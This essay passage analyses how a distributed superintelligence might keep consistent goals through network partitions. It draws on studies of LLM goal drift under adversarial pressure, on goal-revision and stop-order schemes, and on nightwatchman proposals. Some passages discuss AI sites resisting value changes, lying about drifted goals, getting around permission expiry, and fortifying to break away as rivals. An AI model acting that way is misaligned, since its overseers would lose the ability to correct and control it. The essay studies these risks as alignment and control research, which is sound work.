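Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. They instructed each model either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions, then sent it news stories and emails in favor of the other goal. They scored drift from 0 to 1 by how much less of its budget a model invested in line with its goal under this pressure than without it. With a simple instruction, average scores over 20 runs ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal and from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal. Telling the models that their assigned goal was their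 only one removed most of the drift.

The drift returned in another version, where the models were supposed to pursue profits for a while and then go back to cutting emissions. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 rounds of pursuing profits, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went back to buying the right stocks in all 240 of its runs. The models drifted more by failing to sell stocks than by buying the wrong ones. Arike and colleagues think the models were mainly repeating the pattern of their earlier behavior, but call the evidence only suggestive.

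In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) ran newer models through the same simulation ten times each and found that they hardly drifted under pressure. The newer models then took over from GPT-4o mini after 30 rounds, with access to the full record of its drift. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction. Two models that reasoned before answering seemed to recognize the right goal but had trouble pursuing it, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini reliably returned to it. In a simulated emergency room, by contrast, every model but Qwen3-235B recovered well. If a superintelligence had the same weakness, merging records after a partition could spread one group's drift to the other.

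None of these tests compared copies of one model, but their repeated runs give some indication of how copies might differ. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow during 12 tasks and planted comments in the code that argued for breaking it. They ran each model ten times. When the rule put speed ahead of security, GPT-5 mini obeyed it at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task. One of the ten Grok Code Fast 1 runs broke the rule at every step, and the other nine never did.

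Copies of the same model sometimes drifted in different directions and sometimes in the same one. The runs differed in details such as task order, much as an AI's sites would differ in what happened to them. Drifting in the same direction is in one way more dangerous, because comparing the sites wouldn't reveal it.

A longer experiment shows how far isolated copies can diverge. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 on identical simulated islands for 30 hours each. The copies had no task, only a note describing them as curious and easily bored, and each kept its own written memories. Eight climbed the island's tallest peak. Another never learned to jump while moving, never got onto a raised platform, and spent most of its time arranging blocks into shapes such as a butterfly and a sailboat.

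These copies had no assigned goal to drift from, so the experiment is evidence about beliefs and habits. When Cloos and colleagues deleted a false belief from the written memories, the copies performed better. This is mildly encouraging for a distributed AI, because its sites could exchange and correct written memories after a partition.

*Entropy in Conversational AI* (2026) reports a similar pattern in pairs of simulated agents that started out identical. They diverged more when they had different histories, but the study tested only ten pairs. Even identical histories don't guarantee identical behavior. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) describes two runs of Qwen3-32B on the same programming task, with the model's usual randomness turned off. Their reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens (words or parts of words) and then differed, and only one run solved the task. Sites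 that used a frozen common program to predict each other would need one that always gave the same output for the same input.

Identical instructions may not give differently trained models the same values. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) checked whether agents expressed their assigned values in their first two conversations, and concluded that a description of a person's background probably can't override what a model learned in training. An AI that builds its sites differently therefore runs a greater risk that their goals won't match from the start.

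All the models in these experiments were weaker than the best models of late 2026, and the drift tests used goals given in written instructions, not learned in training. A superintelligence might hold its goals much more firmly. But the experiments show that preserving the words of a goal isn't always enough to prevent drift.

### Correcting a goal during a partition

An AI whose goals could never change would be stuck with any mistake in them. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that an institution could instead resist all changes except those from a few approved sources, such as voting or moral reflection. The approved procedure would then stay fixed, so every site could keep a copy of it, and anything the procedure could change would be shared data.

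Suppose version 1 of the AI's goal is to protect the coast's registered residents. After the network breaks, A, B, C and D notice that this leaves out seasonal workers, and they adopt version 2, which covers everyone. A storm then threatens two districts near E, which has enough pumps for only one of them. The northern district has 6,000 registered residents and nobody else. The southern district has 5,000 registered residents and 4,000 seasonal workers. E should protect the north under version 1 but the south under version 2.

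E can't tell whether the others have revised the goal. If it acts immediately, it may follow an outdated goal, but if it waits, both districts flood. The CAP theorem applies to the goal just as it did to the fuel level.

The goal is harder to handle than the fuel in one respect, because E could work out the most fuel the other group might have released, but a revised goal could contain anything. The AI can reduce this uncertainty by restricting revisions in advance. If a revision may only add to the people the AI protects, E still can't tell which district to choose, but it can rescue people from a flooded street without worrying that the new goal forbids it.

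The AI can also make sure that E's goal is at worst out of date. If every revision needs votes from four of the seven sites, E, F and G can't adopt a rival version 2 of their own. The versions then form a single numbered series, and each order can carry the number of the version it is based on. A site that receives a higher number than its own obtains the new version before doing anything else, and machines reject orders with a lower number than the highest they have seen. If a pump ship that has worked for A sails into E's region, it will reject E's version 1 orders and let E know that version 2 exists. This adds almost no overhead, but it doesn't help E until something arrives from the other side.

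To limit how long E can follow an old goal, the AI can use a lease. Each site may act under version 1 for a fixed time, and then has to stop unless a majority has renewed its authority. The group of four can either wait for the old authority to expire before version 2 takes effect, or switch immediately and accept that the two groups may follow different versions until then. The choice of time limit has a cost either way:

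| How long authority lasts | Longest time E can follow a superseded goal | How long E, F and G stand idle in a week-long partition |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | One hour | Nearly seven days |
| One day | One day | Six days |
| One week | One week | No time |

These figures assume that the sites renewed their authority just before the break and that their clocks are accurate. A short limit makes sense if a faulty goal could be disastrous, and a long one if corrections are likely to be small.

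The system could instead require all seven sites to agree to any revision. E could then act on version 1 with confidence, unless the break came during a vote and left E unsure whether the others had agreed. But a single isolated site would block every correction, and if that site had been destroyed, the goal could never change again. An enemy who preferred version 1 could keep it in place by isolating one site.

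Even when a revision arrives, a site may fail to act on it. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 rounds, then rewrote the original instruction to make cutting emissions the goal. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. Either they hadn't noticed the change, or they gave more weight to what they had been doing. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasoned before answering was much better at switching. An AI should therefore check how a site behaves after a revision, rather than rely on the site having received it.

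### Stopping a site that can't hear the order

A stop order is also a write. Suppose A, B, C and D discover that digging for the sea wall is weakening an old dike, and order every site to stop. The order can't reach E, which will keep digging if it treats silence as permission.

Expiring permissions solve this. If E may dig only while it has a permission less than an hour old, the other group can stop it by not renewing the permission. Digging then ends everywhere within an hour, even if no message gets through. The drawback is that any break in communication longer than an hour also stops the work, even if nobody wanted that. Some work is also dangerous to stop, such as running a pump that keeps a tunnel dry, so the AI would need to define a safe state for each kind of work beforehand.

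Stopping needs less coordination than continuing. If nobody can cancel a stop order, no new information can overturn it, so by the CALM theorem a site can safely obey one as soon as it hears it. Permission to continue depends on nobody having ordered a stop, and a site can't confirm this without hearing from every other site. The AI could therefore let a few sites order a stop but require a majority to issue a new permission. If intruders might have taken over two sites, a stop order should need signatures from three, so that at least one is honest.

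The machines should also check the permission themselves, because a site whose goals had changed might ignore the expiry. Relatively little research on today's agents addresses safeguards like these. In *Always-On Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 435 works related to agents that keep memories, permissions and commitments from one task to the next. They found more work on storing and retrieving such records than on revoking or repairing them, and they call rollback the rarest capability. They warn that a saved credential can keep granting access long after a user meant it to lapse, and that an old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent retrieves it more readily.

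### A bad change that reaches every site

Delivering a new goal quickly helps only if the goal is right. In June 2025, a faulty policy spread to every Google Cloud region within seconds and disrupted services worldwide. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), a page by Google's customer Ventrata, reproduces Google's report on the incident.

A program called Service Control checks whether each request to Google's services is authorized. On May 29, Google added a feature to it, releasing the code one region at a time. The code contained an error that only a certain kind of policy would trigger, and no such policy appeared during the rollout. On June 12, a new policy with blank fields entered the database. The system copied it to every region almost instantly, and Service Control crashed in all of them.

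Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and switched off the faulty feature everywhere within 40. One large region took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover, because so many copies of the program restarted together that they overloaded the database. The outage also took down the system Google uses to report outages, so Google posted its first notice about an hour after the crashes began.

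Google concluded that even data it needs everywhere almost at once should spread in stages, with time to detect problems. For an AI's goals, this would mean deliberately running two versions for a while. If the AI tried a revision for a day at each site before passing it to the next, its seven sites would take a week to adopt it and would not share a goal until then. The rollout in May also shows the limits of this approach. A new goal might work well for a week and go wrong only in a situation that hadn't yet come up, possibly at every site at once.

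Google Cloud (2026) describes two more recent failures of this kind. In February 2026, a change to a safety filter that serves all Gemini models caused errors for nearly two hours, until engineers reversed it. In October, a British data center lost its main power supply. Its main and backup controllers ran the same program and read the same sensors. A second supply line was disconnected from the building but still carried power farther up, so both controllers registered that the building had power, and neither started the generators. The odds of one in 29 billion for a stored goal hold only if the copies fail independently, so a shared error of this kind would invalidate them too.

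Google's engineers could undo the faulty changes because they still wanted what the system did before. If all seven sites had adopted a faulty goal, perhaps none would want to go back, since each would judge by the new goal. The AI would need something the change had not affected, such as people or a stored judge that still held version 1, with the power to reverse any revision for a fixed period. If a partition kept the faulty goal from reaching E, F and G, they might be the only sites left with the better goal. The rule about version numbers would then make them give it up as soon as the cable was repaired.

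### When the two sides want different things

If E's group is merely behind when the links return, it can adopt version 2. That won't bring back the pumps it already sent north, but the goals will match again.

Rival goals are harder to deal with. Majority voting stops both groups from officially revising the goal, but rivals could still arise if the AI had let isolated groups make revisions without a majority, or if learning had changed one group's goals without anyone noticing. In the second case, both groups would still report version 1, so the sites would have to compare how they would decide the same test cases. Asking each group to state its goal might also help, because in experiments by Arike and his colleagues, the models that drifted most were also the most likely to state the wrong goal at the end. But a superintelligence that wanted to keep its new goal would have a reason to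 lie about it.

It is easy to write a rule that gives every site the same goal again. The sites could all adopt whichever text comes first alphabetically, and this would satisfy every equation for a mergeable data type. Finding a rule that doesn't favor one side is much harder. If two groups have seen the same evidence and still want different things, they can't settle the disagreement by measuring something, as they could if their records of a fuel tank differed.

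Suppose the group of four now wants to move a threatened town inland, and the group of three wants to keep it in place and build a wall. They could also move half the town and protect the rest. One way to choose is to score each option against both goals and add up the scores.

| | Move the town | Move half | Build the wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of four's score | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| Group of three's score | 0 | 6 | 10 |
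| Total | 10 | 12 | 10 |
| Total with the group of three's scores tripled | 10 | 24 | 30 |

The compromise wins at first, but a goal doesn't determine the scale of its scores. Tripling all of one group's scores makes the wall win instead, even though that group would still make the same choices, including between gambles.

The AI could require each group's scores to run from 0 to 100, which would make the compromise win again. But the result would then depend on which options are on the list. If someone adds the option of abandoning the coast, the group of four scores it at 0 and the group of three at −90 on the original scale. Neither group would choose it. But on the new scale, the group of three's other scores become 90, 96 and 100, so the group appears to care little which of those options it gets. Moving the whole town now wins with 190 points, against 156 for the compromise.

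Other rules have more obvious biases. One vote per site favors the group of four, and one vote per running copy would reward whichever group copied itself more. If the latest revision wins, each group has a reason to revise the goals again.

Two groups with different goals could still negotiate a deal, in effect as separate agents. Finnveden and his colleagues suggest that parties with different values might jointly build AI systems that serve and enforce a compromise, and both groups might well prefer this to a fight. The terms would depend on what each group could do without a deal, so the group with more sites and pumps would probably get more of what it wanted.

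The sites can do better if they choose a rule before any break, while they all have the same goal. For example, they could agree to return to the last version they shared and reconsider both revisions using all the evidence. Stored judges from before the break could then decide which revision, if either, the old goal supports. This rule favors the old goal, but both groups once accepted that goal. It would also discard any improvement that the old goal didn't support.

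But by the time they reconnect, at least one group may no longer want to follow the rule, since it could lose its current goal by doing so. Arike and his colleagues mention earlier research in which language models sometimes tried to prevent changes to their values without being told to. The AI could make compliance more likely by having both groups' authority over its machines expire unless the judges renewed it. That would work only if neither group had found a way around the expiry during the partition.

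## Whether a divided AI still rules as one

If two groups of sites emerge from a partition with different goals, and neither can make the other yield, the planet has two rulers. Most partitions would end better, and in many cases it would be unclear whether the AI had ever stopped being a singleton. Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires a single agency at the top that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain. He didn't write it for network partitions, so applying it to a cut-off group takes some interpretation.

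He says many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another, but a world government wouldn't be a singleton if there were independent space colonies within reach of Earth. A partition on Earth stops messages, but ships, trucks and missiles can still travel between sites A, B, C and D and sites E, F and G. So whether the AI is still a singleton depends on whether E, F and G have become independent.

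### Waiting, acting alone and breaking away

Suppose E, F and G make no new decisions until the links return. They don't themselves threaten the AI's supremacy, but its control over their region partly lapses. They can go on collecting taxes at the old rate, but can't change the rate or settle a new dispute over land. A government that loses touch with a province for a week in a snowstorm is normally still that province's government, and the same seems true here, provided nobody else steps in. If a militia seized the region's ports, the waiting sites would not stop it unless they had standing orders for such a case, so a long wait could also end the AI's supremacy.

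If the three sites instead act alone and rejoin later, two groups make decisions for a while with no authority above them. On a strict reading of Bostrom's definition, the AI is not a singleton during that time. But Bostrom uses "agency" broadly enough to include a self-enforcing moral code with no one in command, as long as it is prescriptive enough to coordinate behavior across a whole society. By that standard, singleton status is a matter of degree. Promising 130 units of fuel out of 100 is a small failure of coordination, building two incompatible sea walls is a larger one, and a war between the regions would surely disqualify the AI.

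During the partition, E, F and G remain part of the AI because they will later submit their decisions for review and accept the result. The other four sites can't observe this at the time, so they may find out only after the repair whether the planet had one ruler or two.

Sites E, F and G could also refuse to rejoin. The singleton would survive if the other sites could overrule them within days, because its power to prevent threats covers internal ones. But the three sites would end the singleton if they held out, even without conquering anyone, as would the independent space colonies.

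### How long a group needs to become a rival

To become a rival, a cut-off group has to change its goals enough to refuse to rejoin, and it has to be able to resist the others. Let *g* be the time its goals take to change and *r* the further time it needs to gather resources and build defenses. A partition of length *D* then produces a rival only if

$$D > g + r$$

This is a rough rule inferred from the definition, and either time can be close to zero. Suppose learning in isolation would change the group's goals in a year, and the group would then need six months to fortify itself. A week-long partition is far too short. If an intruder rewrites the goals of all three sites on the first day, *g* is almost zero, but a week is still too short because fortifying takes six months. If those sites also control most of the planet's missiles, one day may be enough.

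A fast AI's goals might change quickly in calendar time. At a millionfold speed-up, a week-long partition would give it the equivalent of 19,000 years to think, enough for reflection to change any goal it can change. Accumulating resources is harder to speed up. Takahashi points out that every physical process takes its own time, and that an AI trying to improve its hardware has to wait for the results of physical experiments. An AI that wanted to survive partitions intact should therefore limit what each group of sites could seize, as well as try to keep their goals fixed.

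Takahashi also gives a reason to doubt that the larger group could outthink the smaller one. He argues that an agent dominates its opponents only if it has an effective answer to everything they might do. Each improvement in predicting them can require multiplying its computing power, so dominance requires orders of magnitude more computing power than they have. He is writing about separate agents, but the argument also applies to the parts of a divided AI once they compete. If the seven sites are equal, a four-three split gives the larger group only a third more computing power than the smaller, and even a six-one split gives it only six times as much. To be sure of winning, the majority would need something the minority lacked, such as control of the power stations.

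He argues that a chance advantage can also become permanent if its holder uses it to gain further advantages before the others catch up. A partition could easily create such an advantage, for instance if all the chip factories were on one side of the break.

Sites can become rivals even if their goals never change. If each site is instructed to "keep my region supplied", A and E have identical instructions but seek the same fuel for different regions. While the links work, a shared procedure for dividing the fuel may hide the conflict. The instruction "keep every region supplied" avoids the conflict and is just as easy to write, but it has to be in place before the links break.

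### Whether large minds come apart anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the parts of a very large system can keep the same values, even when the links between them work. He explains why in Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Carl Shulman's paper on *emulations*, which are software copies of human brains. Shulman expected groups of emulations with shared aims to win out over others because they could coordinate so well. Hanson reads Shulman as treating values like a small file that every part of a large mind can easily store. To keep copies loyal, Shulman suggested that their owner could test them in staged situations, inspect their software, and replace each one after a short period of work with a fresh copy from the same saved state.

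Hanson answers that it is far from obvious that values can be separated from the rest of a large mind. When parts of a system adapt to different local circumstances, he writes, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences might take a lot of resources. Species and human organizations show this pattern. The parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family do, and a firm is more united than a nation. Regularly replacing an AI's copies from one saved state would also lose much of what they had learned, because copies that specialize in different tasks may be impossible to merge. Shared values don't guarantee good coordination either, as when the two dam sites flooded the town.

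If the argument is right, it applies on Earth too, because it doesn't depend on distance. It assumes that values are hard to separate and hard to check. The experiments on goal drift give some support to the first assumption, since models sometimes stopped following a goal that was still in their context. The comparison with species and firms is weaker support, because neither can restore its members from a saved state or read their minds.

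A partition would make checking harder, since no inspector from the other group could reach E. But E could still restart its own copies from a saved state.

One reply to Hanson is that light is fast and information is easy to send, so the parts of a future system would share what they learned and have little chance to develop separately. Settled regions could beam research results to distant settlers, who would report back what they found. Hanson answers that parts can diverge without being completely cut off. In a partition they are cut off, so the reply doesn't apply.

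Another reply is that a large AI can tolerate some drift, as long as the parts that turn against it are too few or too weak to threaten it. This argument holds even during a partition, and it fits a definition that requires supremacy but not uniformity. But how many parts turn against the AI depends on where the network breaks. A single site controls a large share of the AI if there are only seven sites and very little if there are a thousand, so spreading power over many small sites would make the AI safer.

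Others expect a growing AI to divide for the sake of performance. The speed of light and the size of atoms limit how fast one line of thought can run, and if many lines work closely together, the connections between them grow roughly as the square of their number. Seven lines form 21 pairs, and 700 form 244,650. On this view, a mind that keeps growing eventually has to split into independent minds, which might start out identical and merge from time to time. Keeping their aims aligned would then be a problem within the AI itself.

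This could also happen on Earth, or inside one building. But it is no reason to expect a singleton to end, because a singleton can contain any number of independent agents. The number of connections is also less of an obstacle if most pairs of sites rarely need to communicate.

### Earth, Mars and the stars

Most doubts about central control concern space, where help takes far longer to arrive. Nautilus' *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* argues that a cosmic government probably could not respond to a conflict in time, and compares it to a government whose police arrive three weeks after a robbery.

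In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson argues that making distant colonies wait for approval from the center would be very hard. Giving colonists an equal say would slow every decision for everyone else. Control would also have to succeed everywhere, because a single colony that escaped it for good could fill the universe with its descendants. He concludes that a strong world government might prefer to ban settlement beyond some manageable distance.

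In the same essay, though, Hanson expects much stronger global government on Earth in the coming centuries. His doubts about ruling the stars are therefore no evidence that a planet is too large to rule, and they give a ruler a reason to stay on a single planet.

History gives a rough idea of how much communication delay a government can survive. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) cites Kevin Kohler's observation that empires have held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the 19th century. Nobody knows how quickly unity breaks down beyond that. The table compares the delays over three distances with this limit, first in calendar time and then for minds that think faster than people.

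| Distance | Time for a message, one way | Speed-up at which it feels like three months |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite sides of the Earth | 0.1 seconds | 80 million |
| Earth to Mars | 3 to 22 minutes | 6,000 to 43,000, depending on the planets' positions |
| Earth to the nearest star | 4.2 years | None (the delay is already 17 times too long) |

Earth and Mars are both far inside the three-month limit in calendar time, which is the measure that matters for governing people. Subjective time matters more if the worry is that fast minds will drift apart. To a mind sped up a millionfold, a message from Mars seems to take between 6 and 42 years, and one from the far side of the Earth little more than a day. So Cannell's argument that fast minds can't stay united applies to Mars at speeds that would cause little trouble on Earth. The limit is only a loose guide, however, because the governors of Australia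 weren't copies of the ministers in London, as the parts of a divided AI could be.

A link to Mars could be slow but reliable, so a long delay is not in itself a partition. The parts of the AI on each planet could decide everyday matters separately and make long-term plans together. About every two years, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and interrupts radio contact for around two weeks. The AI would know the dates in advance, and a relay station off to one side could carry messages around the Sun.

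Distance also makes it harder to anticipate a rival. Takahashi argues that to dominate another agent, an AI has to predict that agent's behavior further ahead than the time a message takes to travel between them. On Earth, that means a fraction of a second plus the rival's reaction time. To dominate a superintelligence in a colony at the nearest star, the AI would have to predict its behavior more than four years ahead.

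It would then have to reach the rebels. A plane can reach almost anywhere on Earth within a day or so, and a spacecraft can reach Mars in months. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright, Mullan and colleagues, 2014) estimates that travelling the distance to the nearest stars at the speeds of today's outbound probes would take on the order of 100,000 years. Wright and colleagues see no physical obstacle to much faster ships, but even at a tenth of the speed of light, a ship would need 42 years. Because it couldn't leave until news of the rebellion had arrived, the rebels would have about 46 years to prepare.

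The journey between galaxies may protect rebels from attack. An essay quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) argues that an invasion fleet has to slow down when it arrives and can't count on finding anything there to help it stop, so it has to carry fuel for braking and more fuel to accelerate that fuel. A distant colony might therefore need little time to make itself secure, so *r* would be small. On Earth, the rebels would have to build their own defenses within range of everything the rest of the AI owned.

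Claims that competition will favor the most expansionist colonies also depend on interstellar conditions. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, shows that the colonists who can keep advancing fastest would come to hold the leading edge of a wave of settlement. He assumes, among other things, that colonists' values vary or can change, that colonies are free to act on them, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed star systems. A partition on Earth might satisfy the first two assumptions for a while, but E wouldn't be racing anyone to unclaimed land permanently beyond the other sites' reach.

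At still greater distances, waiting longer for a reply doesn't help, because the expansion of the universe carries galaxies out of contact. *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization* (2022) estimates that the Milky Way and a settlement outside our local group of galaxies could complete at most about 2,770 exchanges of messages in total. For more distant settlements, the number falls to zero. Once two parts of the AI can no longer affect each other, Bostrom's remark about distance applies, and each can be a singleton in its own region.

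### A nightwatchman on every probe

Forethought, a research organization, accepts that no central government could police other star systems. If an aggressor conquered a galaxy, its neighbors might not hear of it for millions of years and would have little reason to go and fight. Forethought therefore proposes that every probe leaving the solar system carry a superintelligent *nightwatchman* to do the policing. The name comes from the minimal state in Robert Nozick's political philosophy, which does little more than enforce contracts, protect property and defend against attack.

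The nightwatchman would stay powerful enough to overrule everyone else in its colony. It would watch heavy industry, check every new superintelligence, and stop any probe that tried to leave without a copy of the nightwatchman on board. It would require colonists to respect property rights and forbid them to destroy the universe (in case physics allows this) or create suffering on an astronomical scale. Otherwise they could live as they liked. The nightwatchman might also enforce agreements between star systems and perhaps collect taxes.

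A network of nightwatchmen would largely have Bostrom's first power, since no rival could arise if every nightwatchman worked. It would have the second only in part, because it would protect territory and might tax it but would leave most of government to the colonists. It could be the kind of singleton that consists of a self-enforcing code, though its code might be too narrow to coordinate a whole society. Either way, the network would stay unified by making very few new decisions, since two nightwatchmen a hundred light-years apart can apply an existing law immediately but need at least a century to agree on anything new.

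The proposal relies heavily on the code staying fixed. Forethought would let legitimate authorities update it, for instance after a vote, but says the most distant settlements will eventually be unable to receive updates. Long before then, different star systems would have different versions in force for years at a time, the same problem a revised goal creates but on a far larger scale. Forethought hopes few updates on dangerous technologies will be needed, because scientists will have learned most of what matters before the probes leave. Moral mistakes in the code could be harder to foresee.

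*That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017), which considers how civilizations might plan over such distances, suggests an alternative to relying on updates. If nobody can renegotiate a plan once it is under way, it may be rational to leave room in it from the start for other views of what is valuable. A civilization might also choose aims that survive drift. In *A causal limit*, one motive for endless expansion requires colonies to share values over cosmic distances. But expansion would also continue if each colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy. Rules that every colony has its own reason to obey would survive drift in the same way.

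Verification has to be nearly perfect. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, over the whole future, to be well below one. It imagines billions of galaxies, each with millions of inhabited star systems, which would mean at least 10^15 nightwatchmen. If each had a one-in-a-trillion chance of failing, about a thousand would fail. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software could make them reliable enough, but would probably oppose the plan without a strong guarantee that the nightwatchmen would enforce only their narrow code. Hanson's objection applies here because a nightwatchman has to keep learning to stay ahead of every other mind in its system, and nobody nearby is strong enough to check whether the learning has changed its values.

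Identical nightwatchmen would also share any bug, and by design no colony could overpower its own nightwatchman. If they were built differently, it would be more likely that at least one was flawed, and one flawed nightwatchman might be enough to let a dangerous colony loose. Forethought suggests that the nightwatchmen could switch themselves off once galaxies had drifted out of contact, since a disaster in one galaxy could then no longer spread to the others.

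#### The same idea on one planet

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes a single artificial superintelligence (ASI) as night watchman for Earth. It would stop invasions, large-scale bioterrorism and the building of rival superintelligences. Because everyone involved is on one planet, the major powers could agree on its duties beforehand, and could later amend them or retire it only by consensus. If the United States and China couldn't trust a shared system, each might build one to oversee the other's part of the world. The proposal leaves open how the two systems would settle a disagreement, and without an answer, the planet would have no single agency at the top.

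A ruling AI could combine the two proposals by putting a small nightwatchman at each of its seven sites. During a partition, the nightwatchman at E would let the site release fuel within its quota and respond to storms, but would cut the site's power if it tried to rewrite its goals or take over the region's missiles. E, F and G could then act alone without gaining the means to break away. This is an inference from the two proposals. One weakness is that the site might be much cleverer than the nightwatchman, which would therefore need a control that cleverness couldn't easily get around, such as a physical switch.

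The nightwatchman at each site wouldn't have to be nearly as reliable as the ones on the probes. If each of the seven had a one in a thousand chance of failing during a partition, and they failed independently, all seven would work in more than 99 partitions out of 100. When one did fail, the other sites would be a day's flight away. They could replace a faulty design everywhere soon after discovering the fault. A correction would take 40 years to reach a colony 40 light-years away, and the nightwatchman there might no longer accept it.
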